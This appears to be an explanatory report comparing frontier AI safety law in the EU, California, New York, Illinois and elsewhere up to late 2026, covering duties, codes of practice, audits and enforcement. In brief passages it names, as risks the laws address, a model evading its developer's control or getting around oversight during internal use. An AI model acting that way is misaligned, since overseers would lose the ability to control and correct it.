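# Comparing national AI safety legislation: the United States, the European Union and other countries in the late 2020s

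## What AI safety law covers and what forms it takes

AI safety law consists of rules that try to prevent disastrous harm from the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the large general systems that answer questions, write software and increasingly operate computers on their own. Lawmakers have in mind a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, breaks into computer systems without human direction, or escapes its developer's control. The European Union's duties for developers of these models began to apply in August 2025. California's governor signed the first such American law a month later, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Goodwin explained in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Other governments have chosen looser measures, such as promises that companies sign or public institutes that test models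 by agreement.

Older bodies of law already apply to AI. Product safety law deals with things that have a known purpose, such as a car or a pacemaker. Data protection law governs how organisations handle personal information, and anti-discrimination law forbids unequal treatment on grounds such as race or sex, whether a manager or a computer program makes the decision. These laws mostly apply to particular uses, such as selling a device, storing a medical file or rejecting a job applicant. AI safety law applies earlier, to the model itself, because thousands of products can run on one model and its developer cannot foresee every use.

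The EU put both kinds of rule into a single law, the AI Act. Much of the Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses, and the rules for these resemble product safety and anti-discrimination law. A separate chapter covers the general models underneath, and this is the Act's AI safety law in the sense used here. Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England drew a similar line in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They first acknowledged fairness, bias and privacy as problems that need attention, then turned to "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The two categories overlap. The same governments worried that frontier systems could amplify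 disinformation, and the EU counts damage to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms its model rules address.

### The terms in the laws

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. The governments at Bletchley defined it as a model that matches or exceeds the abilities of today's most advanced models. This relative definition works in a declaration but badly in a statute, because read literally it covers only the leading models, it changes with every release, and a company about to train a model cannot use it to tell whether the law will apply.

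Most legislators have therefore fallen back on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. California defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, so developers run many thousands of chips at once.

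The EU and the American states also use different terms for the harm their laws address. The EU's term is "systemic risk", which appears in the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. These models can perform many distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a systemic risk, without using any numbers, as one that is specific to the most capable of these models and has a significant effect on the EU market. The effect may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale from the model into the products that depend on it.

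California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) uses numerical thresholds to define catastrophic risk. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, as well as falls in share prices.

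A model can meet one definition and not the other. If the worst a model could plausibly do was steal $200 million from banks without supervision, the damage would fall below California's $1 billion threshold and would not count as a catastrophic risk there. The European Commission could still argue that the risk was systemic if the weakness ran through many products. The definitions differ more on slow harms. A model that gave millions of people slightly bad medical advice would cause no "single incident", yet its reach alone might bring it within the EU's wording. California's definition gives developers more certainty about where they stand, while the EU's can cover harms that nobody thought to list but leads to arguments over what counts as significant.

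### Legal forms, and three questions to ask of them

Governments have used five legal forms for these rules. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In American usage, a regulation is a more detailed rule that an agency issues under a power granted by statute. In the EU, the word also covers laws adopted jointly by the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. The AI Act is a regulation of this second kind, so it resembles an American statute more than an American regulation. An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only through powers that the Constitution or a statute already provides, and often it is not meant to bind them. For example, an order on advanced AI that President Donald Trump signed in June 2026 directed agencies to ask companies for early access to their models, according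 to NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access to Advanced AI*. Companies remained free to decline. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the administration had cut the period for this voluntary review from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed.

The remaining forms appear less binding. A code of practice describes in detail how to do something properly, and companies may adopt it. A voluntary commitment is a promise, usually public and often made in a government's presence.

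To judge how much force a rule has, it is more useful to ask whom it binds, who checks compliance, and what follows a breach than to rely on these labels. SB 53 binds frontier developers and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports, and the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Unusually, a large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own safety framework, the account it must publish of how it assesses and limits severe risks.

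The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is harder to classify. The European Commission calls it a voluntary tool in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that it creates no binding obligations. Companies can refuse to sign, and those that sign can withdraw at any time. But refusing changes little about a company's legal duties, because they come from the AI Act and apply to signatories and non-signatories alike. Signing gives a company an accepted way to prove that it complies.

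A company that does not sign the code of practice must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

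The Act binds the developer, and the AI Office checks compliance. The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) dates the start of the Act's enforcement framework to 2 August 2026. The fine is for infringing the Act, since the code has no penalties of its own, but the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. The code therefore belongs with binding law, because only the method of proving compliance is optional.

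On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House that Trump called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' findings. Each company forms its own partnership with an auditor, and Trump suggested that a group of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Rugaber and colleagues report no penalty for a breach.

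Breaking a promise of this kind may still damage a company's reputation or lead to the legislation it hoped to avoid. The signatories themselves wrote that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law over time. A court cannot enforce a purely moral commitment, but if a large developer copied the accord's audit into the safety framework it publishes in California, skipping the audit would expose it to a penalty under SB 53.

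### How the EU and the United States make law

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state without national legislation, and people and companies can rely on it in their own country's courts, according to *European Union regulations* on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal. The EU also has a slower instrument, the directive, which sets a goal and leaves each country to write its own law to achieve it. EU legislators chose a regulation for AI, so frontier developers have one legal text for the whole bloc.

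In the United States, Congress makes law for the whole country and each state makes its own, so a developer that offers a model nationwide can have duties under several state laws at once. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. This is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper 2023), a primer for members of Congress, distinguishes two kinds. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law, and implied when courts infer from a federal law's structure and purpose that Congress meant to override state law.

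A single sentence in a federal statute could override state laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also bars the state's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Preemption requires federal law, so a voluntary accord would not displace state laws. Until Congress passes a statute on frontier models, the binding American rules written specifically for them come from the states.

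### The common starting point: Bletchley and Seoul

Governments started from a shared, non-binding statement. At a summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023). They agreed on a description of the risks and resolved to study them together. They also agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, and accepted that national approaches might differ. Four leading developers agreed at the summit to allow testing of their systems before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

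At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the companies themselves made promises. Sixteen signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute later counted 20. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits each company to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in February 2025. Each company also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model whose risks it could not bring below them. The companies chose their own thresholds and faced no penalty for breaking the commitments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (quoted in Tech Monitor, 2024). California's legislators came to a similar view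 in 2025, finding that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily but that the reporting was too uneven to protect the public and should be compulsory.

Elsewhere governments took other routes. The table gives the main form each had chosen by 6 December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Main form | Does it bind frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Regulation (the AI Act), with a code of practice as one way to comply | Yes |
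| California | Statute on disclosure (SB 53) | Yes |
| New York | Statute on disclosure | Yes, from 2027 |
| Illinois | Statute on disclosure and independent audits | Yes, from 2027 |
| US federal government | Executive order and voluntary commitments | No |
| South Korea | Statute with safety duties | Yes |
| Japan | Statute to promote AI | Only loosely, with no penalties |
| China | Administrative rules that require filing before release | Yes, for services offered to the public |
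| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute; a public institute tests models by agreement | No |

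## The European Union: binding duties and a central regulator

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished applications, and general-purpose AI models. It sorts systems by the risk of their use and models by capability. The Commission's 2021 proposal had only the rules for systems. The Parliament and the Council added the chapter on models during the negotiations, as Tristan Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service recounts in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026).

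The top tier of the Act's first track bans nine practices outright. The European Commission's list includes social scoring and the mass scraping of online photographs to build facial recognition databases. In the next tier, a company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it and show before sale that it meets the Act's requirements. Most other applications carry light duties or none.

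Frontier models can't be classified by a single use, so the second track places duties on the model's developer, whatever its customers build. Article 53 sets basic duties for every developer of a general-purpose model, and Article 55 adds heavier ones for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Frontier models fall into this class.

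The tracks also have different supervisors. National authorities enforce most of the rules on systems. Only the Commission enforces the rules on models, through its AI Office, so a frontier developer answers to one regulator for its models instead of 27 national ones.

### What developers must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a developer to write a technical file on its model and keep it current. The file covers how the developer trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The AI Office or a national authority can ask to see it. The developer must also give companies that build the model into their own products documents explaining what it can do and where it fails. It must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training, the only one of these documents that must be public.

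Developers of open models do not have to prepare the technical file or the documents for other businesses. To qualify for this exemption, a company must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the numbers, set in training, that make the model work), its architecture and information on its use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so developers of open and closed frontier models have the same duties.

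Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The first is evaluation (*Article 55*, Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes the Act's text online). The developer must test the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. It must also carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm, and document the results.

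The second duty is to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from the model's development, release or use. If an evaluation shows that a model can write working malicious software, for example, the developer must also judge how much damage that ability could do across the EU and act to reduce it.

Third, the developer must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and stated that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. That assurance gives developers less reason to file late.

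The last duty is to provide cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, which would undo much of the work done under the second duty.

All four duties are loosely worded. Article 55 does not list required tests or set a deadline in days for incident reports, and it requires only "adequate" security. It is also unclear whether the duties apply to models that a company uses only in-house. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that the duties do not apply to a model it has not yet released, and the Commission could answer that the duty to assess risks from development would then mean very little.

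A developer must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, but it does not need a license or other permission from the Commission to release the model.

### The Code of Practice

The code of practice for general-purpose models turns these broad duties into procedures. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every developer of a general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) covers only models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure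 their models.

A developer that follows the chapter writes two kinds of document, one of which is a safety framework for the whole company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drafted a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) describes how the developer would identify and analyse risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It also covers measures to make the model safe and protect it from theft, the qualifications and resources of evaluation teams, monitoring after release, and the use of independent outside assessors.

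The framework is supposed to govern companies' decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises two of the Code's measures: signatories must base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and they must assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the company. The companies at the Seoul summit made similar promises in 2024. In both cases the developer makes the first judgement of what is acceptable, which is a weakness, but a regulator can now demand the documents behind that judgement and test the model itself.

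The second document is a report on each model, which the developer normally sends to the AI Office before release. It shows how the developer applied its general framework to the model, and includes the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The developer must update the report as circumstances change. The report is harder to keep vague than the framework, because the developer must explain why a particular model was safe enough to release on a particular date, and the AI Office can check that explanation against the model.

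Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code. The European Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. TechInformed found no Chinese company among the signatories. It also reported that Meta rejected the whole Code as too restrictive and said that it set Europe "down the wrong path". xAI signed only the safety chapter, which deals with severe risks, and accused the drafters of "overreach" in the rest.

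Following the Code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, which would mean that it counts as complying with the law until somebody shows otherwise. Article 53 gives that presumption only to companies that follow harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Until such standards are available, a company can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission may not be convinced. Reuters described the benefit of signing as legal certainty, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

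The EU restated this in July 2026 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment to the AI Act better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not provide the presumption. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve codes through an implementing act, a kind of secondary legislation. Instead, the Commission publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. Frontier developers cannot obtain the presumption through standards either, because the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to Marcelin. Every frontier developer, whether or not it has signed a code, must therefore persuade the Commission case by case that it complies.

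### The AI Office's powers

For the first year the model duties were binding but the Commission could not enforce them. Its powers began on 2 August 2026.

The mildest power, under *Article 91* of the AI Act, lets the European Commission request the documents that a developer must keep under Articles 53 and 55, plus any other information it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92* after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also use this power to investigate a systemic risk, particularly when the Act's scientific panel of independent experts raises an alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests.

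In July 2026, the European Commission adopted procedural rules for such evaluations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request the model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did. Otherwise, the company could watch the tests and learn what the regulator was looking for. It is unclear whether the AI Office has the staff and computing power to use this access fully.

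Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a developer comply with Articles 53 and 54, the second of which requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. It may request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores a request can be fined.

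The first of these powers leaves a gap because it does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If a developer neglected its incident reports but an evaluation of its model raised no serious concern, the Commission could fine the developer for the past breach, but it would have a weaker basis in Article 93 for formally requesting that the developer fix its reporting.

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €1.2 billion for a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, and €15 million for any developer with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must first find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It can impose fines for breaching the Act's duties, withholding information, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out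 a requested measure. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

Developers also have procedural rights under the July rules. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings, and the developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Investigative steps restart this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

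These periods would be far too long if a dangerous model were about to go on sale, and the July rules contain a faster power for such cases. Before it opens proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points at first sight to an infringement. It can use these measures to keep a model off the market, which is the closest EU law comes to a veto on release. This power may be open to challenge, because the Commission adopted the rules under Articles 92 and 101, which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines but do not mention interim measures. A developer that received such an order might well argue in court that the Commission had no authority to give itself this power.

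In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical talks with developers its first tool of choice and promises to continue them, using its formal powers where talks fall short. That approach may soon change, since Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

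The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider effort to simplify EU law. Legislators were in a hurry because the rules for many high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

The Parliament adopted its position on the text on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June, according to the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette and the authoritative record. Marcelin's adoption date of 29 May is therefore wrong. The Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures and "nudifier" app ban* (2026). The two institutions' presidents signed it on 8 July, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

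| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

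The postponement thus applied only to the systems track, and frontier developers gained no extra time for their models. Models released before August 2025 keep the original Act's transition period, which runs until 2 August 2027.

The European Union gave the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Like Article 55, the high-risk rules use broad terms, so companies need standards to know, for example, what counts as an adequate accuracy test. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025. Marcelin reports that they missed this deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, after the Omnibus had passed. The European Union also blamed member states' delays in setting up the national authorities that would supervise the rules, and argued that applying the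 rules on schedule would have made compliance much more expensive.

The lack of standards cannot fully explain the delay, since the model rules also had none and were not postponed. The model rules probably stayed on schedule because frontier developers already had a substitute for standards in the Code and a working regulator in the AI Office, while companies selling recruitment software often had neither. There are also so few frontier developers that a regulator can settle doubtful points by talking to each of them.

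The Omnibus centralised some supervision by giving the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. For example, the AI Office supervises both Google's model and an assistant Google builds on it, while a national authority usually supervises an unrelated retailer that builds an assistant on the same model. Exceptions apply in areas such as policing, border control, banking and products with their own safety laws.

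The AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, examine records and seal rooms when inspecting the AI systems it supervises. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company obeys. Its powers over models, set out in Articles 91 to 93, include no comparable right to enter a developer's offices, so the Office has stronger inspection powers over a company's chatbot than over the model underneath it.

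### Too much regulation, or too little

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the lawyer Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the EU overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only bought itself time, because a company that found the requirements excessive in 2026 will face largely the same ones in 2027.

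The defenders reply that the Omnibus did more than move dates. It widened the concessions for smaller companies and took machinery out of the Act's direct scope, so that manufacturers would not have to comply with two overlapping laws. It also gave the Commission power to limit the Act's requirements wherever another product law already offers equal protection. Raposo's complaint about the substance still applies to companies outside those groups, such as a large seller of recruitment software, which faces nearly everything in the original Act.

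Her argument applies less to frontier models, which are on the other track. Complaints about that track have come from Meta and xAI, and from the US administration, which according to Bertuzzi accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. The European Commission replies that the great majority of developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden, because the heavy duties fall only on the few companies that make the most capable ones. It can also point to the long list of signatories. That list is weaker evidence than it looks, because some companies may have signed to avoid the extra questions that those who refuse can expect from the AI Office.

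Frontier developers have a stronger case when they complain that they can't be sure what will satisfy the regulator. A company can follow every measure in the Code and still risk a fine of 3% of its turnover if the Commission later decides its safeguards are inadequate. Precise rules would remove that risk, but they would soon be out of date, because a test that was demanding in 2025 may be trivial for the models of 2026. The EU has chosen the more flexible approach, using a code that experts can rewrite much faster than legislators can amend a statute.

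The opposite charge is that the delay weakened the law, and the Act's treatment of older systems supports it. The high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before they began, unless its design later changes significantly. The 16-month delay therefore extended this exemption to systems first sold during those months. A recruitment program that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay on sale indefinitely without meeting the requirements, provided its maker does not significantly change its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The delay may also give companies less reason to help finish the standards, since unfinished standards can postpone rules they dislike.

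Supporters of the Omnibus can reply that rules protect few people when companies don't know how to follow them. Without standards or functioning authorities, companies in different countries would have interpreted the same rules differently, and the careful ones would have spent the most on compliance. Software also changes often, so many systems will lose their exemption at the next major redesign. The Omnibus also added a protection, the ban on intimate images made without consent.

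This reply is convincing for a single delay of fixed length. The criticism that the EU has weakened its rules mostly fails for frontier models, because the EU never postponed the duties that cover them and the Commission's powers began on schedule. For the rules on AI systems, whether the criticism holds depends on what happens in 2027. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, and only one standard was finished 14 months before the first date. Legislators may soon have to choose between enforcing the rules without standards and postponing them again.

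## California, New York and Illinois: disclosure and audits

California, New York and Illinois have all chosen disclosure laws, which leave the safety standard to the developer. The developer writes and publishes a safety framework, and the state can penalise it for departing from that framework or making misleading claims about it. Illinois has also added an outside auditor. Under a law that sets the standard itself, such as the EU's AI Act, a court or regulator judges whether the developer was careful enough, whatever it had promised. California's legislature tried to set a standard before it chose disclosure.

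### The bill California's governor vetoed

California's Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), was written by state senator Scott Wiener and passed the legislature in August 2024. It would have required a developer to take reasonable care that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything beyond training and testing. Before training began, the developer would have needed to be able to shut down the model and every copy it controlled. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

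The bill also listed factors that courts could consider when judging reasonable care: the quality of the developer's written safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and whether it was worse than the protocols of companies with comparably powerful models. A developer with a weak protocol could therefore have lost in court even if it had followed the protocol fully.

If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. The bill covered newly trained models only if they cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first violation involving one would have been at least $10 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages and a court order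 to stop the violation.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify".

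SB 53, Wiener's next bill, did little to address Newsom's complaint about size. It kept the same threshold for training compute and reserved its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue, so a small specialised model still falls outside it. Its only concession on this point is that California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change the definitions. SB 53 also dropped the earlier bill's standard of care, ban on unreasonably risky releases, shutdown requirement and proposed Board of Frontier Models.

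Legislators then cut SB 53 further to satisfy its opponents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they caused actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

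### California: frameworks, reports and whistleblowers

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies at those thresholds, its use of outside assessors, and the protection of model weights from theft. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A company that rarely uses outside assessors could therefore cover that subject by saying so.

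The developer must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this rule lets a company weaken its framework, release a model the next day and explain the change several weeks later. A court might take a stricter view, because the company would have departed from the only framework the public could see.

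Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model or substantially modified version. All must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

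SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act about models that a company uses only in-house. The framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

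SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish transparency reports too, but the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalty only from large developers, according to the statute's text in AGORA.

The law's whistleblower rules apply to frontier developers of any size. A developer may not punish a protected employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee punished for reporting can sue. If a dismissed employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

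These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, the law's term for reportable incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed the group. California's general labour law already protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, so "illusion" is too strong. But that law does not help an engineer outside the safety team who reports a serious danger that breaks no rule. An earlier draft of SB 53 also covered contractors, but the final version does not. These gaps matter because a disclosure law with no inspectors depends on insiders to reveal when developers break their promises.

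### New York: registration and an oversight office

New York's legislature passed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She wrote that it imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, gives the start date as 1 January 2027.

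The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced most of the original text with California's wording. The original covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on training compute, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), whereas the final law uses California's revenue test for large developers. The original set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Willkie, 2025), which the final law reduced to $1 million and $3 million. The original also required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the final law does not.

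The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates a permanent office in the Department of Financial Services that receives developers' reports and can make rules. Large developers pay its running costs in proportionate shares. The attorney general can sue under the act, but private citizens cannot.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. The statement names the company, its offices, its contacts and its main owners, and the company must renew it at least every two years. This registration is much weaker than licensing, because the statement does not have to cover the safety of any model and the act does not require the office to judge whether a model is fit for release. But the state learns from it which companies it is supervising and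 whom to call after an incident.

New York's framework requirement may also prove stricter than California's. Both laws list the same subjects, but a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one, while California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A company that wrote one vague sentence on thresholds would have a harder time defending it in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* nevertheless calls the two required frameworks identical. Unlike California's law, the RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

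### Illinois: the outside auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must have a disclosure statement on file, as in New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the biggest duties, publishing a framework and hiring an auditor, until 1 January 2028. The delay to the framework matters little, because California already requires companies of this size to publish one.

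This is the only one of the three states that requires an audit. Each year a large developer must hire an outside body with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and anything else it reasonably needs, but the developer can impose security rules, such as restricting note-taking or making the auditor read documents on the developer's premises.

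The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor also describes any material departures, recommends improvements and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

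Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification. But the auditor verifies only compliance with the act. Suppose a company promises to test each model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model exceeds a certain threshold. The auditor can check whether the company ran the tests and added any required safeguards, but the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the threshold was sensible. SB 1047 described its audit in similar terms, but its auditor would have checked compliance with the duty of reasonable care, and so would have had to judge whether the precautions were good enough.

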